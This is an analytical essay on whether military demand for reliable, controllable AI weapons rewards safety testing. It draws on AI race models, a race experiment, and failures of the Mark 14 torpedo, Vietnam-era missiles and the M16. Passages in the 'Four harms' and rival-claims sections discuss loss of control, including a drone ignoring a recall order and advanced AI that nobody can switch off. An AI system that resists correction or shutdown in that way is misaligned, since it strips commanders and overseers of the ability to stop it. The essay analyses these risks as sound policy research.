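# Military demand for reliable and controllable AI: does safety give states an advantage?

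## What armed forces mean by a safe system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognise targets, guide drones, sort intelligence and plan operations. Their leaders say they want this software to work when troops need it and to stay under a commander's orders. People who work on AI safety want systems that behave as intended and that someone can correct or switch off, which sounds similar. If the two goals are the same, spending on safety also makes a state stronger, and military competition gives every state a reason to be careful. But competition may reward states that skip safety checks if the goals differ.

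The question is practical because some governments are in a hurry. In September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone projects and speed up the adoption of drones. The officials in charge have set October 1, 2027 as its start date, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

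### An early drone or a tested one

Suppose a commander needs a drone that finds its own targets. The manufacturer can deliver one today that has flown well in demonstrations but hasn't been tested in fog, against decoys or near friendly vehicles. Or it can test the drone in those conditions, fix the problems it finds, and deliver a better version in six months.

Whether it is better to take an early drone or wait for a tested one depends a good deal on how long the fighting lasts. In an invented example, a unit gets 100 drones a month. The early version hits 30 targets per 100 flights, and the tested version, which arrives six months later, hits 60. After six months, the commander who took the early drone has 180 hits and the one who waited has none. After twelve months, each has 360. From then on, the commander who waited gains 30 more hits a month than the other.

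Safety involves a trade-off when more of it means less speed, higher expense or worse performance for a state. Safety and usefulness are complementary when making a system safer also makes it more useful to the state that owns it. The imaginary drone can illustrate either case, because six months of testing hurts the army in a war that ends within the year and helps it in a longer one. A commander could also use the untested drone at first and replace it with the tested one in month seven. On this arithmetic, that gives 540 hits after a year, more than either choice alone. It only works if testing still goes ahead once the untested drone is in use, and if that drone's failures are limited to missing its targets.

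Something similar happened with the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) recounts that the programme's managers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic danger, in which a rotor sinks into its own downwash and loses lift. In April 2000 a V-22 crashed from that cause, killing 19 service members. The programme manager later admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. The example was chosen partly with hindsight, and programmes that skipped tests without an accident leave much less of a record.

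### The vocabulary

Defence officials usually use several narrower terms instead of "safe", and a weapon can do well on one and badly on another. The definitions of reliability, robustness, controllability and steerability below follow the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security.

Reliability is how dependably a system does what its users require under the conditions it was built for. If a drone's maker promises 60 hits per 100 flights against tanks in open country on a clear day, and troops get that rate in those conditions, the drone is reliable even if it is useless in fog.

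Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change or an opponent interferes. The same drone might encounter snow, smoke, plywood tanks or jamming (radio interference that cuts or corrupts control links, navigation or sensors). In war, opponents deliberately look for conditions that make a system fail, while in most engineering those conditions arise by chance. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American rulebook on the subject, counts jamming, decoys and cyberattacks among the causes of a weapon's failure, alongside coding errors and operator mistakes. If anything, AI makes robustness harder to achieve. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will have the same weaknesses as any other AI. Robustness also involves lasting trade-offs. Scharre points out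 that equipment that meets military specifications is often bulkier, heavier or harder to use.

Controllability is the ability to watch what a system does and to correct or stop it. For example, an operator might call off a drone attack after seeing a school bus on the video feed. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. Controllability can conflict with robustness. An operator needs a radio link to call off an attack, and jamming can cut that link. Engineers can make a drone harder to defeat by designing it to work without the link, but the operator then has more difficulty stopping it.

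Steerability is the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards chosen objectives. Much of this shaping happens before a mission. Staff officers might adjust a target-planning program so that it ranks air-defence radars above supply trucks and never proposes a hospital, and then check that it follows these rules in cases they had not listed. Steerability adds little to a simple guided missile but matters more for software that learns or plans.

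Test and evaluation covers the trials and analysis that establish what a system does, before and after fielding (giving it to units for use in operations). For example, a drone unit might fly for a week against soldiers who play the enemy and use jammers and decoys. The Department of Defense requires realistic trials like this, against adversaries who adapt. The benefit comes from the repairs that follow and from commanders learning when not to use the drone.

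An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. A more recent example is the Russian V2U, deployed in February 2025, which can reportedly pick and attack targets without radio contact. In a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the target or the specific group of targets, and the weapon may carry out the rest of the attack. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, for example, could keep chasing a chosen target after losing contact with the operator.

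A weapon's category does not depend on its hardware alone. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. A change of orders could turn the same aircraft into an autonomous weapon overnight. It is also unclear what counts as the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, regardless of which drone or missile carries the explosive.

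### Four harms, and who bears them

"Safety" can refer to protection from any of four harms, and people who agree that military AI should be safe often have different ones in mind. With the commander's drone, they look like this:

- Failure to work. The drone flies past an enemy tank, or crashes on the way, and the tank goes on firing.
- Fratricide, an attack by a force on its own side or its allies. The drone takes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one.
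- Harm to outsiders. It hits a tractor or a clinic, or strays across a border and strikes a state that was not in the war.
- Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an advanced AI system. A single drone offers only a weak version: it ignores the recall order and keeps hunting until its battery runs out. The serious version involves AI with far wider reach, which nobody can switch off.

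When a drone fails to work or kills friendly troops, the army that chose it loses the battle or its own soldiers, usually soon enough to connect the loss with the choice. It therefore has a reason to prevent these failures even without a treaty or moral argument.

Armed forces care about preventing accidents, but they accept some risk even when they bear all the harm themselves. Accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the force, and Scharre describes this as business as usual. The Pentagon's engineering standard for safety, MIL-STD-882E, defines the aim as "acceptable risk", pursued "within the constraints of operational effectiveness and suitability, time, and cost" (quoted in Fairley, Pyster and Squires, *System Safety*). The 2023 directive on autonomy similarly defines minimising failure as reducing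 unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, because a weapon could avoid all unintended attacks by never firing.

When a military system harms outsiders, most of the consequences fall on people other than its owner. The owner wastes a munition and may face a war-crimes case, angry allies, retaliation or, in the worst case, a second enemy, but these consequences differ from state to state and may come late or never. The foreword of the MIL-STD-882E standard, the Department of Defense's *System Safety*, commits the department to protecting personnel from accidental death and injury, and defence systems and property from accidental damage. That wording does not obviously cover civilians in a war zone, but other American policy does. The 2023 directive counts excessive civilian damage as an "unintended engagement", along with any other attack on something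 the commander did not mean to hit. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023) sets out work on linking the engineering standard with the Pentagon's plan for reducing civilian harm.

Policy therefore determines how much weight outsiders get, and large military powers seem to want to control that policy themselves. In November 2026 the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations on legally binding rules for autonomous weapons, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026). A government that cares about civilians may still oppose a treaty because it doubts that its rivals would comply, but its opposition leaves civilians dependent on what each system's owner decides.

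Self-interest alone does not give a state enough reason to guard against losing control of its AI systems, even though it would suffer, possibly as much as anyone. The state that moves faster would keep the military advantage for itself, while every country would bear the risk of a system that nobody can stop. A government that weighs only its own share of that risk will accept more of it than the world as a whole would. Commanders also have no experience of a serious loss of control to learn from, whereas every army has seen weapons misfire.

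Most of the argument about safety and military advantage depends on this difference in who is harmed. If history shows that armies reliably fix rifles that misfire, that is good evidence that they will fix drones that miss. It is much weaker evidence that they will stop drones from hitting tractors, and weaker still that they will hold back an AI system that wins battles but that they do not fully understand. One repair sometimes prevents several harms, since software that has learnt to tell friendly trucks from enemy ones may well tell tractors from both. Repairs can also conflict, as with the drone that no longer needs its radio link.

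### Two rival claims

One view is that reliability wins wars, so rivals will invest in it. A weapon that misses, breaks down or kills friendly troops weakens its owner, and soldiers stop using equipment they do not trust. On this view, states that test properly will beat those that do not, and the others will copy them or lose. Competition therefore favours safety, even if governments act only out of self-interest. Scharre accepts much of this argument. He calls AI that operates effectively and as people intend a long-run strength, even though the extra testing takes time in the near term.

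The opposing view is that rivalry rewards speed, so rivals will invest too little in safety. While a state waits for test results, its opponent may already have used a new weapon and learnt from it. Each side rushes because it expects the other to do so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes military competition as a pressure to cut corners on safety testing and oversight. Hegseth argued for haste in a January 2026 memo to commanders, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, writing that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that such a strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and not by whether the systems work. The memo partly supports this criticism, since it lists adoption rates among the "decisive variables". But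 the memo only states intent, and officers may still refuse systems that do not work.

Hegseth's argument holds only if a rival is in a hurry and the early system is good enough that having it is better than waiting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the broader assumption that racing ahead without safety measures makes a country more secure, and warns that in the long term the race could produce AI that no one fully controls. The optimistic view also holds only if the owner notices a failure, is the one who suffers from it, and has time to fix it before the war is decided. The first two conditions are easy to meet when a drone misses tanks, but the third is uncertain, and all three are in doubt when an AI system slips out of control.

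Each view could be right about different weapons, or about the same weapon at different times, one in peace and the other in war. Scharre thinks armed forces want systems they can trust but may still field accident-prone ones to get ahead of competitors, particularly in wartime. Working out which pressure is stronger, and when, takes several kinds of evidence.

Theorists can work out the conditions under which testing is worthwhile, but someone still has to find out whether those conditions hold. Combat history shows how faulty weapons harmed the forces that owned them and how long the faults took to fix, but historians know most about the failures that became scandals. Accident investigators can use logs and witnesses to trace, almost minute by minute, how a crew came to fire on a friendly aircraft. They rarely know how often the same equipment worked, or how many more people would have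 died if the weapon had been slower. Safety programmes that have lasted for decades are evidence that an armed force can keep up expensive discipline, but they usually protect something very valuable, such as a nuclear submarine, so the lesson may not apply to a cheap drone. Experimenters can change one thing at a time and watch a system fail, but only in an artificial setting.

Official doctrine records what governments promise, which is poor evidence of what they do. Scharre distinguishes words from costly signals, such as funding for safety research or test facilities, which a state is less likely to provide just for show. Acquisition records can show that funding, as well as which tests a weapon passed or skipped before soldiers received it. Recent wars provide the closest evidence of what commanders choose when they face an enemy and a deadline, but accounts of these wars come largely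 from armies that want to look effective and companies that want to sell drones.

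## Theory: when testing pays and when speed pays

Theorists disagree about whether a government that wants working weapons will still take the time to test them when a rival is close behind.

### The arguments

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that rivalry can push governments into skipping tests, a danger he calls a "race to the bottom" on safety. He nevertheless rejects the idea of an AI arms race. One standard definition requires military budgets to grow by more than 10% a year, and American defence spending on AI research in 2020 was only about $5 billion, or 0.7% of the defence budget. Without competitive pressure, he thinks armed forces would manage the risks more or less satisfactorily. He also argues that an organisation that badly wants a new system may misjudge how dangerous it is, since nobody knows the accident rate yet. Even a slow bureaucracy can rush past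 testing. The American F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, makes a broader argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. He accepts the reasons for seeking technological superiority but argues that superiority is not the same as security. A stronger military deters deliberate attacks, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. New technology also spreads quickly to other countries, and Danzig expects their safety standards to be lower and less well funded than American ones. He concludes that progress towards superiority will probably increase the risk of losing control. This differs from Scharre's claim, because a state could test its own systems thoroughly and still be harmed when a rival's computer virus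 or pathogen escapes.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that strict safety limits made the United States stronger. During the Cold War, engineers such as Chauncey Starr, who had worked on the atomic bomb, developed ways to decide how much risk a society should accept from a technology. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Engineers turn limits like this into permitted failure rates. Under one common scheme, a protective system may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed in the strictest grade, and once in ten in the loosest.

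Khlaaf and Myers West credit these limits with the resilience of American forces and infrastructure, and they warn that relaxing them to win an AI race would help China. They give fairly concrete reasons for the warning. Commercial AI models introduce security holes into any military network that uses them, and developers tend to test the models on general puzzles, which reveal little about how they would perform at tasks like choosing targets. They give less evidence for the historical claim. The United States had strict limits and strong forces, but it was also very rich, and they don't compare its military with a similar one that had looser limits.

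These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different situations. Khlaaf and Myers West describe roughly a situation in which skipping tests weakens a state whatever its rivals do. A state that skips them is then making a mistake, and better advice could correct it. Game theorists have mostly studied a situation in which skipping tests helps each state as long as its rival may skip them too. Better advice would not change much there, since each government would already be doing what suits it best, and both could end up worse off.

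### Races in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that later authors have built on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, there is a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. Enmity, e, measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0 they do not care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

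Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Giving up a little safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning, but also the chance that its victory ends in disaster. With n teams, these two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. If μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Adding a third team raises that chance to 67%. With two teams and half the enmity, the chance of disaster is zero.

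The result depends heavily on the model's choice to subtract safety from a team's score, which means that no team can win by being safer. The model assumes a trade-off between safety and winning, and shows how bad that trade-off can get.

### When a state that is behind gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states with more choices. Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage, which goes to the first to use a new technology successfully. Each state has level 1, 2 or 3 knowledge of the technology. In every period, it has some chance of moving up a level and decides whether to wait or deploy. A state that deploys can use the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or a weaker version that it understands better.

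A deployment can succeed, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster that hurts both sides. The most powerful version available to a state carries the highest risk of disaster, and a version one level below the state's knowledge carries less. A state that reaches level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any risk. Waiting therefore makes a state safer and stronger, but the rival may win in the meantime.

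The winner scores 0, the loser scores −e, and a disaster gives both sides −1. Since e is always below 1, both governments would rather lose than have a disaster, so the model leaves out any government desperate enough to prefer disaster to defeat. The model sometimes has several stable outcomes, and the paper focuses on the one with the least risk, so real races could turn out worse than its results.

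Suppose two states are tied at knowledge level 2, and losing the race is e times as bad as a disaster. If both wait, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is e/2. Deploying the weaker version would end the race one way or another with probability p and cause a disaster with probability d. A state gains by deploying if p × e/2 is greater than d. With d at 1%, the value in one of the paper's illustrations, and p at 14%, both states hold back only if e is below about one seventh. So even mild rivals deploy early when the technology is fairly safe.

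A state that is behind has a harder choice, because the only version it can build is also the one it understands least. For moderately risky technologies, its behaviour depends on enmity multiplied by how well the crude version performs:

- If the product is very low, neither state deploys until it has mastered the technology, and there is no disaster.
- If it is somewhat higher, the state that is behind waits until it catches up. Then both deploy, so the risk is greater in a close race than in an unequal one.
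- If it is high, the state that is behind deploys its crude version straight away. Catching up makes the race safer, because the state can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

In this model, the most dangerous competitor is a state that badly wants to avoid losing and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up. The leader may also hurry when its rival is reckless, since winning first is a way to stop the rival from causing a disaster.

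### How a safer weapon can make a race more dangerous

Stafford and colleagues also changed the size of the trade-off by varying how risky a state's most powerful version is. In one example, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions. Between about 17% and 20%, the trailing state waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker, safer version.

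If engineers reduce the risk per attempt from 21% to 16%, states that would have waited now deploy. With the paper's other numbers, the chance that the race ends in disaster works out to about 4% before the improvement and about 17% after it. Further improvements do help, because both states are already deploying and can't become less cautious. Safety improvements are also more likely to help between bitter enemies, who would probably deploy anyway.

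The paper applies this to autonomous weapons. Governments that have held back for fear of terrible mistakes may decide that a partly improved weapon is safe enough to use. Making the weapon safer makes it worth fielding, so safety and usefulness are complementary for the owner, but everyone else may still be in more danger than before.

In an extension of the model that is closer to ordinary weapons, a disaster hurts only the state that caused it. The main results still hold, even though each state now bears all the harm from its own carelessness, because each still wants to win before the other does. Stafford and colleagues, citing Danzig, note that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people in the Second World War, while the military was moving rapidly from biplanes to jets. An armed force that suffers from its own failures has a reason to reduce them, but it will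 accept many of them if it thinks delay would be worse.

The model also fits ordinary weapons badly in how it treats victory. In the model, one successful deployment ends the race, whereas a drone that destroys a tank does not end a war. Armies that expect to fight for years can recover from fielding a weapon late. The authors concede that the design that gives a state the greatest advantage may sometimes be safer in some ways. They claim only that trade-offs between safety and advantage are common enough to be worth studying.

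### What rivals know of each other

States rarely know exactly how far ahead or behind they are. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the earlier score of capability minus safety but adds luck. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is its score minus its rival's and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 1, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time. If m is 50, it wins more than 99% of the time. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety makes victory much more likely.

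The paper then compares states that know nothing about capabilities, states that know only their own, and states that know both sides'. Knowing nothing is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capabilities. A state that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting corners, while a state that knows nothing cannot tell whether cutting corners would help.

Knowing the rival's capability as well can raise or lower the risk, because two states may both drop their precautions if they learn they are close, but can both feel less pressure to race if they learn they are far apart. On balance, open information is less risky than private information except in very decisive races. In the paper's main example, open information becomes riskier once decisiveness exceeds about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier emphasised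 the danger of too much information, but their model is the extreme case of decisiveness, in which the highest score always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues support their model with historical examples. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. Better information would probably have slowed that race. But the public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. The model can explain both a rush caused by ignorance and one caused by knowledge, so these examples illustrate it without really testing it.

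### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race of this kind online. They recruited 471 participants and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from then on had a 20% chance of being the last.

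The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, and this was more likely the more often they had chosen Unsafe. For a player who chose Unsafe in every round, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The differences between the 10% group and the other two were small to moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals) of 0.34 and 0.32. The 60% and 90% groups were practically the same, with a d of −0.03. This is surprising because, in the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each over a race of average length, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7.

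The researchers predicted in advance that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and their other findings come from searching the data afterwards. In the main analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one, which roughly doubled the odds. This may be partly because some pairs were more reckless than others from the start. When the analysis allows for such differences between pairs, the estimate falls by more than half and narrowly misses statistical significance.

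The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe (p = 0.048), but this result is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round behaviour. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much competition increased risk-taking. People playing for £2 may not behave much like defence ministries, which have more to lose and more time to think.

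### A worked example: how long can a state afford to test?

The race models and the experiment are set up so that a competitor gets ahead by being less safe. Real testing takes time, but it also leads to a better weapon. The example below uses invented numbers to compare the two effects.

A war will last H months. A state can field a weapon now that works with probability r0, or test it for T months and then field a version that works with probability r1. It uses the weapon once a month. Fielding now gives r0 × H successes by the end of the war, and testing first gives r1 × (H − T). Testing therefore wins if

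T/H < 1 − r0/r1.

If r0 is 0.4 and r1 is 0.8, the limit is one half, so in a 12-month war testing is worth up to six months of delay. If the early version works 70% of the time, the limit falls to one eighth, or six weeks. But nobody knows r0 or r1 before doing some testing. A commander who relies on the manufacturer's demonstrations may think the early version works 70% of the time when the true figure is 40%, and so field it too soon.

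A failed weapon can give away a position or kill the soldiers who fired it, but so far the model counts only the missed success. If each failure does the owner as much harm as k successes do good, the value of one use is r − k(1 − r), which replaces r in the inequality.

| Cost of a failure to the owner (k) | Value of one use, early version | Value of one use, tested version | Longest test worth doing, as a share of the war |
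|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1/2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 6/7 |
| 0.8 | −0.08 | 0.64 | any test that ends before the war does |

When k is 0.5, testing is worthwhile for the state even if it takes just over ten months of a 12-month war. When k is above two thirds, the early version does its owner more harm than good, and the state should not field it however urgent the war is. The best theoretical case for complementarity is that a force should want more testing when its weapons' failures hurt it more, even if it cares about nobody else.

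A government's calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose a weapon's failures don't hurt the government that owns it but damage a neutral village, and that each failure does half as much harm as a success does good. A government that counted this damage would test for up to 6/7 of the war, while one that counted only its own gains would stop at half. If the weapon could cause a shared catastrophe, its owner would stop somewhere between these two points, because it would count its own share of the damage and ignore the rest.

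*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much such neglect might matter for three competing AI companies. In the main scenario, they complete the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest. Depending on how dangerous the technology is, Gan attributes 44% to 65% of the extra risk to the contest for the prize, and the rest to the harm that each company ignores in its decision. If rival states behave similarly, making them answer for all the damage they cause would reduce their haste but not eliminate it.

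Learning in combat favours early fielding. Suppose the early weapon improves in use, and after L months it is as good as the tested one. Fielding it now is better whenever L is less than T/(1 − r0/r1), provided the war lasts long enough for either approach to finish. With the original numbers, and if failures do no harm, that limit is twice the testing time, so early fielding would still be better even if it took 11 months of combat to match the improvement from a six-month trial. If each failure cancels out half a success, the improvement has to come within seven months. Someone also has to record the failures and report them to the engineers, and the enemy will be studying the weapon as well.

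Testing has a much smaller downside in peacetime, because it doesn't use up months of a war. Suppose a state expects any war to last eight months, and a failure does no harm beyond the missed success. If war breaks out today, six months of testing leaves the state with 1.6 successes, compared with 3.2 without testing. If war breaks out after the tests, it gets 6.4 instead of 3.2. Testing is the better choice unless the state thinks the chance of immediate war is above two thirds.

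Armed forces should therefore enter wars with well-tested weapons, but the Mark 14, an American torpedo that went into the Second World War with serious faults, is a famous exception. One likely reason, which Scharre points to, is that an armed force at peace gets little direct feedback on how it would perform against a real enemy, whereas a company soon finds out whether customers like its product. The officials who decide how much to test also face deadlines unrelated to war, such as the funding deadline that the V-22's managers were trying to meet.

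## Weapons that failed in combat: torpedoes, missiles and rifles

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo in American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War. Warships had gained thicker armour and anti-torpedo bulges since the previous war, so its designers meant it to pass under a ship and explode beneath the keel when its exploder detected the ship's magnetic field. It also had a contact exploder in case it hit the hull.

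Submarine captains soon found that it often did nothing. According to the Navy's official historian in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017), the submarine *Sargo* fired 12 torpedoes at four targets on 24 December 1941 and missed with all of them, even though the last four shots were perfectly set up.

### Three faults in one torpedo

The Mark 14 torpedo ran about 10 feet deeper than set, so many passed too far below their targets for either the magnetic or the contact exploder to work. When captains corrected for the depth, the magnetic exploder began to set off torpedoes too early. When the Navy switched off the magnetic exploder, torpedoes reached the hull but many failed to explode, because the contact exploder was faulty too. It failed most often when the torpedo hit at a right angle, the angle captains aimed for.

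The Navy could have found all of this in peacetime, but Cox writes that it never fired a production torpedo at an actual target before the war. Each one cost about $160,000 in today's money, the Bureau of Ordnance (the office responsible for naval weapons) had a small budget, and factories could not build enough of them. In exercises, crews used a practice warhead with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. If the torpedo passed under the target ship, the Bureau counted the shot as a success. This test could not show whether a torpedo would explode, and a torpedo that ran too deep would easily pass the test.

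When captains complained, the Bureau blamed their aim. In mid-1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the south-west Pacific, had his crews fire torpedoes into nets and measured how deep the holes were. The Bureau objected that his practice warheads had upset the torpedoes' balance. He changed the warheads and got the same result, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. The Bureau gave way after a letter from Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy.

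By then, Pacific submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production, with little success. At $160,000 each in today's money, those torpedoes cost about $128 million. Testing twenty live torpedoes before the war would have cost about $3 million, plus some old ships for targets.

The dispute over the magnetic exploder took longer to settle. By 1943 most captains estimated that a tenth of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau's figure was 2%, according to War History Online's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal of 1941-43*. In April that year the submarine *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Seven would have hit, but they exploded too soon and did only light damage to one ship. Lockwood, who by then commanded all Pacific Fleet submarines, collected similar reports and decoded Japanese messages describing the early explosions,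 and got permission to switch the device off. He then had crews drop warheads and fire torpedoes at cliffs, which showed that the contact exploder was also faulty.

According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the Mark 14 torpedo's depth fault was officially admitted in August 1942, the order to disable its magnetic exploder came in June 1943, and its contact exploder was repaired in September 1943. The historian Clay Blair, quoted by Zimmerman (2013), wrote that the Navy took 21 months of war to isolate all three faults, and that each was discovered and fixed in the field over the Bureau's opposition. By early 1944 the Mark 14 was very reliable and was sinking many Japanese ships.

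### Missiles over Vietnam

American fighters fired nearly 600 air-to-air missiles over Vietnam between June 1965 and September 1968, and about one in ten brought down an enemy aircraft. War on the Rocks gives the fighters' overall record as two victories for each loss, compared with ten to one in Korea. Those ratios come from different wars against different pilots, so they are weak evidence of how well the missiles worked.

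Much better evidence comes from the Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), usually called the Ault Report after Captain Frank Ault, who led the review. It compared firings of the Sparrow, a missile that steers by radar reflections from its target, in production tests of new missiles, by fleet units in the United States, and in combat. A shot succeeds only if every stage works, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates for each stage.

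| Stage | New missiles in production tests | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's missile control system and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Missile's motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew fires correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole shot succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

Most of the fall, from 57% to 23%, had already happened in the United States, with no enemy involved. Crews made many more mistakes in combat, but eliminating those mistakes would have raised the success rate only from 13% to about 19%. The rate would have been about 27% if the control system and the missile had worked as well in combat as in production tests.

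Engineers had optimised the missiles to hit a large bomber flying straight at high altitude, but over Vietnam pilots fired them at small fighters turning hard near the ground. A Sparrow took about five seconds to launch after the pilot committed to the shot. The aircraft's computer could not calculate whether a low, turning target was in range, so the pilot had to judge by eye. When experienced pilots practised on an instrumented range, about half of their simulated shots were outside the missile's limits. Production tests did not reveal many of these problems because they mainly covered the missile rather than the whole system and imitated combat poorly.

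The simpler Sidewinder, which homes on heat, did better than the Sparrow. During three months of the review, the Navy fired 12 Sparrows in combat without a kill, while Sidewinders shot down two aircraft. The Air Force's Falcon, which the Navy's review did not cover, had no proximity fuze, so it had to hit the target directly. Its heat seeker also needed cooling before launch, and the coolant lasted only a couple of minutes.

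Ault's team put much of the blame on how the Navy bought its missiles. It preferred fixed-price contracts because they looked cheaper, and it set quality "goals" instead of requirements. Companies then spent only as much on quality control as they needed to get the product accepted. The Navy had planned reliability studies for the newest version of the radar control system and for the Sparrow, then cut them back for lack of money. The control system broke down every five to ten hours. The Navy had improved the Sparrow's performance over the years, but its reliability stayed about the same. Ault recommended freezing the designs and fixing what the Navy already had, even if that meant giving up some performance improvements.

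The Navy also set up the fighter weapons school that the report had proposed, now known as TOPGUN. Navy crews did much better when air combat resumed in 1972, but they also had improved missiles by then, so it is hard to say how much the school contributed. Ault had warned that repairs could not turn these missiles into true dogfight weapons, which would need a new design.

### The M16 rifle

The M16 is a harder case, because the rifle had real advantages and the Army had good reasons to hurry. It was light and easy to control in automatic fire. In a 1959 field experiment, five to seven men with an early version were as effective as ten with the heavier M14. When American troops went into combat in Vietnam in 1965, commanders wanted large numbers of M16s quickly.

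By then the Army had changed the powder in the rifle's cartridges, because Du Pont could not mass-produce the original to the required pressure and velocity. In the spring of 1964 the Army tested alternatives and approved one from Olin Mathieson. The engineers did not measure how fast the rifle fired with it, according to the Department of the Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968). The new powder drove the mechanism harder, and some rifles fired at close to 960 rounds a minute, above the design limit of 850. The moving parts then bounced as they closed, and the rifle failed to fire.

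In one series of Army trials in 1965 and 1966, the M16 had 20.56 stoppages per 1,000 rounds, or about one every two and a half magazines, while the M14 had 4.76. A Colt weapon nearly identical to the M16, but with a redesigned buffer, the part that absorbs the mechanism's recoil, had 1.38. The samples were small, but the differences were large. Colt, which made the M16, knew about the effect of the powder by September 1965 and proposed a new buffer in January 1966. The Army approved it that July, and production began in December, two and a half years after the change of powder.

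The Army's figures suggest that the powder was only part of the trouble, although Time's *Powder Pains* called it the root. Soldiers most feared an empty cartridge case sticking in the chamber, because this jam was hard to clear under fire, but in tests it became less common after the change of powder. Corrosion and dirt were the more likely cause. The chamber had no chrome plating to protect it, and one inspection of Marine Corps rifles found about 65% unserviceable because of pitted chambers. The Army had run about 250 tests of the rifle, but only two in the tropics, where its troops were fighting. Chrome-plated chambers arrived in September 1967.

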